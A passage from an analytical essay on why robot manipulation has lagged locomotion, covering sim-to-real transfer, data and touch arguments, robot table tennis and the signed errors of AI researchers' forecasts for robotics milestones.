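| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied warehouse items |
| Validated in lab | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom; sorting packages |
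| Significant limits in lab | Cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash; watering plants; inserting small objects; connecting cables inside a PC |
| Early research stage | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |

The laundry rating doesn't conflict with the unmet milestone, because the Epoch AI standard allows a robot to take ten times as long as an average person, requires only a satisfactory fold, and excludes items that need unbuttoning. The kitchen rating also depends on the wording. Physical Intelligence's robot had washed a greasy pan for Holson's gold medal, but no robot had loaded the dishes, put everything away and wiped the surfaces as one job.

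Much of the evidence behind these ratings comes from companies' own videos and figures, which probably make robots look better than they are. Remote help can also hide failures. eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* describes a folding robot that went on sale for homes in February 2026. When it gets stuck, human specialists correct it remotely.

Later results suggest that robots are getting better at working in unfamiliar places, which Rivière and Denain considered the main obstacle. In September 2026, the company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had not seen before. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, which involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9%. In February, Rivière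 and Denain had found no sign that Figure's tidying worked in new locations, so this is progress. But at 56% per task, a robot would complete three chores in a row only about 18% of the time if its failures were independent.

Skills are also becoming easier to move between robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, although all the folding demonstrations it was trained on came from much smaller arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). In October, the company began letting outside developers adapt its latest models to their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

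### Late by old forecasts, early by a recent one

Manipulation is still behind what AI researchers predicted in 2016, but ahead of at least one forecast from 2025. Holson expected the tasks on his list to take about 15 months longer than they did. His forecast deserves some weight because he knows the field well and published the list in advance. But he is only one forecaster, he gave no probabilities, and a public challenge with medals encouraged companies to try those specific tasks.

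The standards also differ. Holson accepted one success at a tenth of human speed, while the 2016 laundry milestone requires a robot to match a paid worker. If Grace's team had asked when a robot would fold a crumpled shirt at any speed, the predicted date of early 2022 would have been too late, because robots were already folding three to six garments an hour before SpeedFolding. Most of the five-year delay on laundry comes from requiring the robot to work as fast as an employee.

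The next year will test the 2022 forecast. If a robot matches a shop employee in 2027, the skill will have been feasible by some point in 2026. That would be four to five years later than the combined 2016 forecast and up to about a year and a half earlier than the 2022 one.

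## Proposed technical reasons for the gap

When Tang and colleagues surveyed robot learning in 2024, several companies already sold four-legged robots with learned controllers, while learned manipulation had few uses outside laboratories. Household robots have improved a great deal since then, but mostly by copying people rather than by practising in a simulator, as the walking robots did. Roboticists have offered several explanations for why simulation worked so much sooner for walking and flying than for manipulation. The explanations overlap, and some fit particular robots badly.

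### How wrong can a simulator be?

Perhaps the most common explanation is that moving around is easier to simulate than handling objects. Ken Goldberg, a UC Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that simulated data works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is "notoriously unreliable for robot manipulation". When a robot grips something, the contact between edges and surfaces keeps changing, the materials deform slightly, and the friction depends on microscopic features of the surface, all of which is hard to measure and harder to model.

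A small calculation shows how friction can matter more to a gripper than to a foot. Suppose two fingers hold a glass of water of mass $m$, each pressing with force $N$. The glass stays put if

$$2\mu N \geq mg$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A 0.3 kg glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in the simulator, a policy that has learned to squeeze as gently as possible will press with 2.9 newtons. If the real value is 0.4, it needs 3.7, and the glass slips. A robot walking slowly on level ground might need a sideways force of only a fifth of the force pressing its foot down, so it would keep its footing at either value. The gripper could squeeze harder to be safe, as domain randomization would teach it to, but that won't work for a ripe peach.

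Policies trained in simulation can walk on real robots even when the simulator is inaccurate, because walking tolerates the resulting errors. Lee's ANYmal crossed mud and moss after training only on rigid ground, and Kumar's A1 walked although nobody had fitted the simulator to its motors. A foot that lands 3 cm from the intended spot usually still supports the robot, and the policy can correct the error at the next step, but a plug 3 cm from its socket cannot be inserted. Goldberg gives the example of a robot carrying a glass of water, where an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether the robot drops it.

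So the simulator's error matters only relative to the error the task allows. This also helps explain why learned walking matured first on four-legged robots. Tang and colleagues point out that these robots are naturally stable, while two-legged robots and quadcopters are more likely to fail catastrophically after a control error. Simulation can still work for a task with a tight tolerance if the simulator is accurate enough. Racing gates leave a drone little room, and the Zurich team got Swift through them reliably only after adding measured errors to its simulator.

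Researchers have also done this for some manipulation tasks. Tang and colleagues describe a system, trained in simulation, that finds machine parts, grasps them and fits them together, thanks partly to better simulation of contact. Cloth is much harder to model, but researchers often train cloth-folding policies in simulation by simplifying the job. The policy chooses where to grab the cloth, and a fixed routine either moves it to a spot the policy has chosen or flings it flat. The simulator then only has to predict roughly where the cloth will end up.

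Hands also have one advantage, according to *Dexterous Manipulation from Locomotion Perspective*, a set of discussion notes comparing the two fields. A hand that drops an object can often pick it up and try again, whereas a fallen quadruped needs a separate skill to stand up. The folding robot that sometimes took five tries to grab a corner still produced a perfect rectangle. Its errors slowed it down, which matters a great deal if the robot is expected to match a shop employee's speed.

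### Rewards

The main reward for walking fits on one line, because the robot only has to match a commanded speed. Policies for hands are more often rewarded for getting an object into a particular position, which can take a long series of movements. One project had to add reward terms just to make the fingers touch the object. According to the discussion notes, gravity also presses a walking robot's feet onto the ground, while it may pull an object out of a hand. Colleagues who commented on the notes weren't fully convinced, replying that gravity also works against a jumping robot and that some walking policies are rewarded for reaching a place.

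OpenAI's robot hand is a clear counterexample. Its main reward was about as simple as a walking reward, and the hand was still unreliable.

Laundry fits the explanation better. At 50 decisions a second, a robot that spends a minute on a shirt makes 3,000 decisions before anyone can judge the fold. XYZ lacks an objective measure of neatness, which suggests that this judgement is hard to automate. Somebody also has to crumple the shirt again after each attempt, while a simulator can reset instantly.

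Most recent household robots avoid the difficulty of writing rewards by imitating people, at least at first. That difficulty therefore helps explain why researchers didn't train robot hands the way they trained legs, but it doesn't explain why robots that learned without a reward still struggle.

### Random ground and real objects

A walking simulator can describe the ground with a grid of heights and a few numbers such as friction. A program can generate as much random terrain as needed and make it harder by raising the steps, which is how terrain curricula work. Policies for hands usually train on a fixed collection of 3D objects instead. *Dexterous Manipulation from Locomotion Perspective* points out that objects have no obvious scale from easy shapes to hard ones. A program can easily make an object heavier or more slippery, but it is unclear whether a mug is harder to handle than a stapler.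 Real objects also bend, open and spill, and people want different things done with each of them.

Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the published results. Reinforcement learning has done best at kinds of manipulation where researchers can list the tasks and objects in advance, such as grasping, assembly and turning an object in the hand. They think picking up and placing anything anywhere involves too much variety for the usual training in simulation.

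Warehouse picking suggests that varied goals are a greater obstacle for robots than varied shapes. Epoch AI's assessment rated it highest of 11 manipulation tasks, although the items differ enormously. The goal is always to move an item from one place to another, and a suction cup needs only one usable patch of surface. According to Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, soft shipping packages and suction cups also evolved together, so the cups now grab such packages faster than any other method.

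### Brooks on touch

The need for touch is a more plausible obstacle to work with the hands than the need for vision. Most such work does require seeing the object, whereas Lee's ANYmal crossed a forest by proprioception alone. But the need for vision can't be the main obstacle, because racing drones depend on cameras and parkour robots on depth images, and both learned in simulation. Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for touch in September 2025.

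Brooks was arguing against companies such as Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on video of people using their hands. These companies cite the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, in which networks learned from enormous amounts of data. He replies that engineers in all those fields first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks have a structure modelled on cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as common words and fragments of words.

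These methods built on long experience of recording, sending and replaying sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has comparable technology for touch, so Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object that has started to slip.

He illustrates the point with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long.

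Brooks also thinks most projects are learning the wrong thing, a policy that turns the current sensor readings directly into a command. People seem instead to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.

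The match videos support a weaker claim than his. The woman eventually lit the match, and she could still feel forces in her muscles and in the rest of her hand. If robots resemble her, a lack of fingertip touch should make them slow and clumsy but not incapable. Most laundry robots fit that description, though they may be slow for other reasons too.

A harder test came soon after the essay, when robots completed most of Benjie Holson's 15 household challenges, largely with cameras and simple pincers. Brooks had used these challenges, which included cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, to illustrate what dexterity involves. The results are strong evidence that many such tasks don't need a human-like sense of touch. But Brooks had also written that anyone could easily think of another fifteen or thirty tasks, and Holson accepted a single slow success as completing a challenge.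 The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a robot without touch could match a person's speed and reliability.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg puts more weight on the quantity of data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot requires video combined with motor commands, and the largest such collection in 2025 held about one year of data, which many robots working in parallel had gathered in less than a year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

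The figure is a provocation rather than a forecast, and Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually. The figure assumes that data collection never speeds up. If the total doubled every year instead, 17 doublings would take it past 100,000 years of data, because $2^{17} \approx 131{,}000$. The figure also assumes that robots need as much data as language models, and nobody knows whether they do. Physical Intelligence needed little new data for most of Holson's tasks, though it had already trained its model on a much larger dataset.

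Data collection has sped up. Generalist's recordings of people at work total more than 57 years, though Goldberg's definition would exclude them because they contain no motor commands from a robot. He is also sceptical of YouTube's 35,000 years of video, because software can't yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images.

Walking robots avoided the data shortage because simulators supplied their training data. At the speed of Rudin's training run, a thousand graphics cards could simulate 100,000 years of walking in about two weeks. The shortage therefore matters only for tasks that a simulator can't represent well enough, so it isn't really separate from the quality of simulation. OpenAI's robot hand showed that a large amount of simulated data isn't sufficient by itself.

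To remedy this, Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now, using both learning and conventional engineering, and recording what they do. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg has a stake in this approach. The data so far also comes from a narrow set of jobs.

### Researchers who expect data to win

In May 2025, four months before Brooks's essay, Goldberg moderated a debate at a robotics conference in Atlanta on whether data would solve robotics. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes both sides. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued that data would be critical. Tedrake described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. With more demonstrations, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once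 had to program.

Aude Billard, of EPFL in Switzerland, replied that robotics differs from language because real data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't".

The supporters of data partly agree with Brooks about touch. Rus's volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids while wearing sensors that record fingertip pressure as well as movement. Tedrake also wants robots to learn from force and touch. They disagree with Brooks mainly about how far today's methods will go once they have such data. Even Tedrake said that solving robotics "may take decades".

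In the newsletter essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Chris Paxton says he thinks data will eventually solve robotics, though he doesn't say when. He credits the recent surge in manipulation mainly to two projects, ALOHA and UMI, which made demonstrations cheap to record. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm did when he was a student. UMI lets people collect data with a special tool, without bringing a robot.

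This suggests that the timing depended partly on the price of hardware, which has little to do with physics. Tang and colleagues say that low-cost quadrupeds spurred research on walking, and cheap arms seem to have done the same for manipulation a few years later. But Paxton doesn't think demonstrations will be enough, and expects robots to eventually improve through their own practice.

### Table tennis and tennis

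Hitting a ball is a form of manipulation, because it changes the state of another object, and robots have improved at it very quickly. Google DeepMind's *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) introduced a robot arm that played at the level of a human amateur. In April 2025 Ace, an arm built by Sony AI, won three of its five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*.

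A year later Ace was beating professionals too. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of its best-of-three matches:

| Opponent | Date in 2026 | Best world ranking | External umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 17 February | 195 (women) | No | 100% |
| Shiomi | 26 February | 32 (women) | No | 75% |
| Ono | 4 March | 296 (men) | No | 0% |
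| Shiomi | 18 March | 32 (women) | No | 100% |
| Okano | 18 March | 179 (men) | No | 100% |
| Kihara | 25 March | 13 (women) | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 25 March | 99 (men) | Yes | 33% |
| Igarashi | 25 March | 211 (men) | Yes | 50% |
| Hirano | 21 April | 5 (women) | Yes | 100% |

After losing to Ace, Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The estimate for men looks too high, since Ace lost most of its matches against Ryuzaki and won none against Ono. The players also had little chance to study Ace because each was facing it for the first time.

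The simulation explanation predicts Ace's success. A ball touches the racket for about a thousandth of a second, and its path afterwards depends mainly on its speed, its spin and the racket's movement. Sony's simulator has equations for the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket, plus corrections learned from real play. Swift's designers had corrected their drone simulator in much the same way. Ace's success also fits the explanations based on variety and reward. Table tennis has one kind of ball and one table, and a program can easily check where a ball lands, although Sony also had to reward Ace for moving into position early.

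Table tennis leaves little room for error, so it should have been harder for robots. A ball travelling at 10 metres per second covers 10 cm in a hundredth of a second, more than the distance from the centre of a racket to its edge. Ace copes partly by reacting quickly. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts its delay at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 milliseconds for elite human players.

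The need for vision was another reason to expect difficulty, but the engineers made vision easier for the robot. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) reports that nine cameras around the court track the play. No human player has such a view, so the matches are a fairer test of the robot's hitting than of its vision.

Work on another arm suggests that a robot's mechanics need not be simple, as long as a model of them can be learned. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) describes an arm with artificial muscles, whose response is hard to capture in equations. A network learned that response, much as Hwangbo's did for ANYmal's motors. A policy trained entirely in simulation then returned real balls as well as an earlier policy, trained on the real arm, had returned virtual ones.

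Humanoids are much further from professional level, but they have learned quickly. AgiBot, which supplied the robots for August's table tennis contest in Beijing, started its project in April. Beijing News' *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026) reports that two robots soon kept up a rally of 77 shots, and that one exchanged 20 shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. Luo Ping, who led the runner-up team, said Ding was feeding the robot balls to prolong the rally, though she placed them much more widely than it was used to.

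Peking University's team needed only about ten days to move its software from an arm on a rail to a humanoid, which suggests that the two kinds of robot pose at least partly the same problems. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports, though, that the humanoids had no onboard vision and relied on ten cameras around the table. Luo's team says it has also built a system that can play outdoors with its own sensing.

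*Humanoid Badminton* (2026) reports that a humanoid trained in simulation returned 89.4% of shots in rallies with a person, with a longest run of 23. The robot also relied on motion capture, and the researchers left out the net. The remaining errors of simulation are clearer in tennis. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026), real shots landed so inaccurately that any ball inside the opponent's court counted as a success.

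On 22 August a humanoid robot made by Galbot played singles against Zheng Jie, a former tennis champion. It returned forehands and backhands, fell on its back while chasing a high ball and got up within seconds. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) gives no score, so it is hard to judge from the match how the robot compares with a good player.

None of this refutes Brooks. *ATHLETE* (2026), a more recent tennis project, fixes the racket to the robot's hand with a 3D-printed connector, so the robot never has to grip the racket or feel it slipping, and its fingers do nothing. Physically, the stroke is more like a footstep than a grasp, because the robot moves its whole body to bring a rigid part to the right place for a brief contact.

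### Turning an object in the hand

That simplification doesn't apply when a hand turns an object between its fingers, because several fingertips touch the object at once and the contacts slide and break throughout the movement. If contact physics were decisive, training in simulation should fail on this task.

Training manipulation policies in simulation has worked better than the difficulty of simulating contact would suggest. Tang and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's work with a block and a cube, other researchers trained policies in simulation that rotate objects of arbitrary shape about arbitrary axes, in some cases even when gravity would pull the object out of the hand. The methods closely resemble those for walking, with broad domain randomization, frequent rewards and training information that only the simulator can supply. Some loss of performance is still expected when a policy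 moves from simulation to a real robot, because contact is hard to simulate, and OpenAI's policy suffered a large one.

The reward explanation correctly predicts that turning an object would be among the easier skills for a robot hand, since an angle is simple to measure. The explanation based on variety of goals predicts this too, because the goal is always a rotation. The sensing explanation fits less well because, although many of these systems use cameras or touch sensors, at least one turned an object using proprioception alone, as Lee's ANYmal did when walking.

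Brooks would not call this dexterity, because he thinks videos of human-like hands show one task at a time and the skill generalizes poorly beyond that task. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues list the next step, turning a tool into the right position and then using it, as an open problem.

### Legged robots that handle objects

Carrying a load can be almost purely a locomotion problem. The 10 kg on ANYmal's back and the loads on Kumar's A1 were extra forces for the walking policy to resist. One team covered in the survey by Tang and colleagues extended this idea to a robot with an arm. The robot's learned policy kept the legs steady under random forces while a conventional planner moved the arm.

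Kicking and grasping require more interaction with the object. Researchers trained a quadruped to dribble a football in simulation, randomizing both the physics and the images, and then used the policy on the real robot without further training. Another team used the teacher-student method to teach a legged robot with an arm to grasp, with a student model that receives only images. These shared methods count against any explanation that treats legs and hands as fundamentally different. Dribbling also fits the simulation explanation, because a kick is brief and a ball that rolls a little too far is still within reach.

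These skills take only a short time to perform and require no memory or planning. Tang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked poorly for longer jobs, such as sorting waste around an office, because a robot trying random actions almost never completes the whole sequence and so rarely earns a reward. The reward explanation fits this case better than it fit OpenAI's hand.

Human data can partly replace that missing reward. In Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes, the model trained with data on human behaviour completed about six times as many chores as the one without it. This is the most direct support for the data explanation, because the trials tested the effect of data, not of a better simulator or a new sense of touch. The results come from Figure itself, and the better model still failed nearly half the time. Those failures could be due to too little data, as Tedrake might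 argue, or to a lack of touch data, as Brooks would.

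## Whether the forecasts show a systematic split

Robots are better at navigation than at manipulation. Rivière and Denain rated 11 manipulation tasks and three navigation tasks: carrying a person through a large building, delivering food, and inspecting pipes and cables underwater. All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot deployment, but warehouse picking was the only manipulation task that had.

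The proposed split is that forecasters dated locomotion too late and manipulation too early. A gap in ability between the two doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, because someone who knows that folding laundry is hard can give it a late date and be right. Only milestones that forecasters dated before anyone knew the result can test the split.

### The errors in one table

For each milestone, the signed error in years is

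$$E = t_{\text{forecast}} - t_{\text{arrival}}$$

The error is positive if robots arrived earlier than forecast and negative if they arrived later. If a milestone is still unmet in December 2026, its final error is unknown, but it can be at most the forecast date minus the current date. For a laundry forecast of early 2022, the error is already −5 years and will become more negative until a robot succeeds.

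| Milestone | 2016, fixed probabilities | 2016, framings combined | 2019, fixed probabilities | 2019, fixed years | 2022 | One person's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km race (locomotion) | 0 | +2 | not asked | not asked | +6 | none |
| Drone beats champions (locomotion) | not asked | not asked | not asked | not asked | not asked | +1 (Gury) |
| Laundry (manipulation) | −5.5, open | −5, open | not due | −2, open | not due | none |
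| LEGO (manipulation) | −0.5, open | −2, open | not due | not due | not due | none |
| IKEA chair (manipulation) | not asked | not asked | −1.5, open | −2, open | not asked | none |
| Household challenges (manipulation) | not asked | not asked | not asked | not asked | not asked | about +1 (Holson) |

All figures are rounded to the nearest half year. The race entries use the Beijing half marathon of April 2026, and scoring by feasibility would add about a year to each. The drone entry uses Swift's wins of June 2022. If only the independent competition of 2025 counted, that entry would be more than a year late. The table leaves out "no earlier than" predictions, which can err in only one direction, and the house-wiring milestone, which isn't due until about 2040.

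Every manipulation error from a survey is negative and no locomotion error is, but neither survey has results for both categories. The 2019 survey had no question about a running or flying robot. In the 2022 survey, only the race has a result, because the laundry and LEGO forecasts aren't due until 2027. When Alexander graded the 2022 survey across all subjects, he found that nine milestones had come early and none late, since almost none had yet had time to be late. The two individual forecasts, one for drones and one for household chores, were both about a year too pessimistic.

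The 2016 survey is therefore the only one in which forecast dates have passed for milestones of both kinds, and it included one race and two manipulation tasks. When asked for dates at fixed probabilities, respondents gave the same date for the race and the LEGO robot. A robot met the race milestone that year. No robot has met the LEGO milestone so far, but it is only half a year overdue, which is a small error for a ten-year forecast.

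### What averaging does to the errors

Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by combining them differently. Grace's team had averaged everyone's probability curves, while Zhang's team took the median of each of the two parameters that define the curves. This moved the forecast date for laundry from early 2022 to early 2024, and the date for LEGO from late 2024 to 2035, which is still more than eight years away.

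They chose the new method because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to extreme answers. But for LEGO, the 2035 date is hard to reconcile with the responses. The typical respondent gave an even chance within ten years in the fixed-probabilities group and a 58% chance in the fixed-years group. Both answers imply an even chance by 2026 or slightly earlier. The later date probably results from taking the two medians separately, which can produce a curve unlike any typical respondent's.

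Averaging the curves from the 2019 framings also shrinks the errors. The averaged forecasts are late 2025 for laundry, late 2026 for LEGO and the start of 2027 for the chair. By those dates, laundry is about a year late, LEGO has only just reached its forecast date, and the chair is not late.

Even laundry's delay, the largest negative error in the table, may not be very surprising. In the combined forecast, the middle half of the probability runs from early 2018 to late 2030, and a robot that matched a shop employee in 2027 would fall well within that range. The delay is more surprising by the forecasts of the fixed-probabilities group of 2016, where the median answer was that laundry had a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years. That deadline passed in mid-2026, so by this answer a delay this long had only about a 10% chance.

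### How often would chance produce this pattern?

Suppose the kind of skill has nothing to do with the direction of the error. Give each milestone one verdict: early for the race and the drones, late for laundry, LEGO and the chair. Any two of the five could have been the early ones, and the number of possible pairs is

$$\binom{5}{2} = 10$$

Only one of those pairs consists of the two locomotion milestones, so chance alone would produce this pattern one time in ten.

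Holson's challenges weaken the result because they were a manipulation milestone that came early, which brings the early milestones to three of six. If two of the six were picked at random to be the locomotion milestones, both would be early in three of the 15 possible pairs, a probability of one in five. Using only the three milestones from the 2016 survey, the corresponding probability is one in three.

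These calculations treat the milestones as independent, which they probably aren't. Laundry, LEGO and the chair all need capable robot hands, so one shared obstacle could delay all three. If the three count as one late milestone, alongside the two early locomotion milestones, the pattern would appear by chance one time in three.

A fairly small sample could be convincing. If three independent milestones of each kind split perfectly, the probability of that split arising by chance would be one in 20, and with four of each it would be one in 70. But the record has only two locomotion milestones, and one of those depends on a single forecast by an executive promoting drone races.

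Small samples also make it hard to detect a general bias. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, if the forecasts were right, 3.9 of the 2016 milestones they tracked would be expected to have arrived by January 2022. By their count, two had. Simulating the forecasts 10,000 times gave a 95% range of one to seven, so a count of two was unremarkable.

### Selection and wording

People bring up robot dogs and racing drones when they discuss forecasting because these robots surprised them. If forecasters had predicted without bias when robots would learn 20 locomotion skills, ten might have arrived earlier than predicted and ten later. Someone who collected only the surprising successes would then find up to ten skills that arrived early and conclude that forecasters always underrate locomotion.

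The survey milestones mostly avoid this problem because Grace's team chose the race, laundry and LEGO in 2016, before anyone knew which would come first. The drone forecast is subject to it because journalists are more likely to preserve a prediction about a machine that later becomes famous. Holson's list has a different bias. He told Scientific American that the list was partly a prediction and that he tried to pick things robots couldn't do yet but soon would. Tasks chosen this way are more likely to be early arrivals than tasks chosen at random.

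The wording of the questions is a more serious problem for the split. A machine that can only run was enough for the race, while the LEGO and laundry milestones require general competence. If the standards had been swapped, forecasters would have predicted when a robot could hurry through a crowded street without touching anyone and when a robot could fold one kind of towel faster than any human, and their errors might have switched signs too.

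Rodney Brooks's 2018 list does include a general forecast about locomotion. He expected that no laboratory robot would be able to get around almost any American home before 2026. In mid-2026 he wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that nobody had demonstrated one. He dismisses the homes in humanoid videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He now thinks his dates for home robots as products, 2030 and 2035, are "in real danger" of being too early. Brooks has a stake in sceptical forecasts, but he also co-founded the company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes. General locomotion doesn't seem to have arrived earlier than forecast.

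### Money and the choice of forecasters

Money clearly affected the race, since the improvement from 2025 to 2026 followed a rush of Chinese investment. The surveys' definition of "feasible" was supposed to exclude the effect of funding, but anyone scoring the forecast has to rely on what labs have shown in public.

The LEGO robot and the chair may be late because few customers would pay for either. Companies do pay for manipulation that saves labour. Rivière and Denain report that the Chinese battery maker CATL, which claims 99% reliability at human speed, uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which are notoriously difficult for robots to handle. Yet Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted the whole job of connecting the cables inside a desktop computer.

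Money is a weaker explanation for the delay in laundry folding. Several companies have worked on it for years, some with paying customers, but none has publicly shown a robot that matches a shop employee. A lack of effort before about 2022 may have slowed them, but respondents to the 2016 survey expected the task to be feasible by then.

The surveys also covered machine learning researchers, not roboticists, a gap that Grace and colleagues suggested future surveys could fill. The few roboticists who gave dates for manipulation tasks were less optimistic than the survey groups. Holson expected his challenges to take longer than they did. Brooks predicted in 2018 that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, or one that carries a parcel from the van into the house. In 2026 he declared both predictions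 correct 18 months early because he had seen no solid demonstration of either robot.

So the negative errors for manipulation may be specific to machine learning researchers rather than forecasters in general. These researchers had just watched neural networks master images and games, and may have underestimated how different physical work is. This remains a guess, because no group of roboticists answered the same questions at the same time.

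### Self-driving cars and trucks

Self-driving is a form of locomotion, since a car moves its own body, and it has received far more funding than racing drones or running humanoids. If forecasters generally underpredicted progress in locomotion, driverless cars should have arrived earlier than forecast.

Company forecasts missed badly in the other direction. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither has happened, so the errors so far are about −5 and −6 years. Ryan Gury, an executive who also had something to promote, made a drone forecast that was off by about +1. All three forecasts concern locomotion, so the kind of skill can't explain the difference. The two car forecasts are famous partly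 because they failed, so a complete list of company forecasts would probably look less extreme.

AI researchers were more cautious about driving. Grace and colleagues reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people by 2027. Respondents who had studied in Europe expected this about three years later than those who had studied in Asia. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked when an autonomous vehicle would drive more safely and efficiently than the median human in a wide range of conditions. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the number of years gave a median of ten years. Those who were given numbers of years and asked for probabilities gave a 20% chance within five years and a 70% chance within ten. None of these forecasts has clearly failed yet, so self-driving is evidence against the split only if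 company forecasts are included.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary but limited service in some places. Brooks reports that Waymo, the market leader, served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. By July 2026 it had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Its rival Zoox covered much smaller areas. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and its cars caused hours of traffic jams in San Francisco on 4 July. Customer agents still answer passengers' calls, remote staff instruct cars that get stuck, and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers have left open.

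Waymo's driverless taxi service is five or six years late or at least five years early, depending on the forecaster and the definition. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would offer a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited part of one major US city, before 2032. Waymo's service looks much like that, which would make his forecast at least five years too pessimistic. He still lists the prediction as open because, he says, everyone in 2018 was promising cars that needed no remote staff. He adds that a Waymo recently would not take him to his house and left him somewhere else, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

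Holson draws a different lesson from Waymo. Its predecessor was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. In 2009, the correct forecast would have been "this year" for a drive on a public road and "in 15 years" for a service he could use.

### Narrow feats and open-ended work

The history of self-driving suggests another dividing line. Perhaps robots arrive early or on time at narrow feats, where a team can prepare for known conditions and measure the result, and late at open-ended work, where the robot has to cope with whatever it meets. This division puts the cases in different groups:

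| | Narrow feat | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 5 km race: on time or early. Drone race: about a year early | Getting around any home: not demonstrated. Company robotaxi plans: late |
| Manipulation | Holson's challenges: about a year early | Laundry and LEGO: late. Chair: late by some forecasts |

The table's columns separate early arrivals from late ones better than its rows do. This split also resembles Rivière and Denain's conclusion that robots work where the environment is "controlled or forgiving". They think warehouse picking succeeds because the company can design the warehouse around the robot.

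But the new division has the same statistical weakness as the old one. Of the six milestones in the table of errors, three were early and three late. If the three early ones are also the only three narrow feats, the probability of that match arising by chance is 1 in 20. That figure depends on calling the IKEA chair open-ended. The 2019 question asks for a robot that assembles "an IKEA chair", given the manual, faster than the median person, which one could easily call a narrow, measurable feat. There are then four narrow feats, three of which came early, and the probability rises to 1 in 5, the same as for locomotion and manipulation. Whether the new division looks better than the old one therefore depends on one debatable label, and labels that rest on judgment are especially risky when they are assigned after the results are known.

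Outside robotics the rule works poorly. Beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds is a narrow task, measurable through an annual contest. The 2016 respondents expected a win by about 2020 and were 90% sure of one by 2022, but no program had managed it when Alexander graded the forecasts. Writing a good history essay is much more open-ended, yet Alexander judged that AI could do it in 2023, which matched the median forecast. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* found the same contrast between text generation and game playing. If open-endedness causes overprediction, it seems to do so only when the work is physical.

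### Forecasts that could settle it

Prediction platforms now have many dated questions about robots. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and Manifold users bet play money. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects questions from both. The end dates given below for its forecasts are approximate.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Machine matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO | October 2025 | Median March 2027 |
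| Robot passes the coffee test | June 2026 | 81% by the end of 2028; 83% by the end of 2029 on a separate question |
| General-purpose robot that learns tasks from video, for under $20,000 | July 2026 | 74% before 2030 |
| Reliable, general household robot | December 2025 | 49% before 2030 |
| Robot completes surgery without human intervention | June 2026 | 45% by early 2030 |
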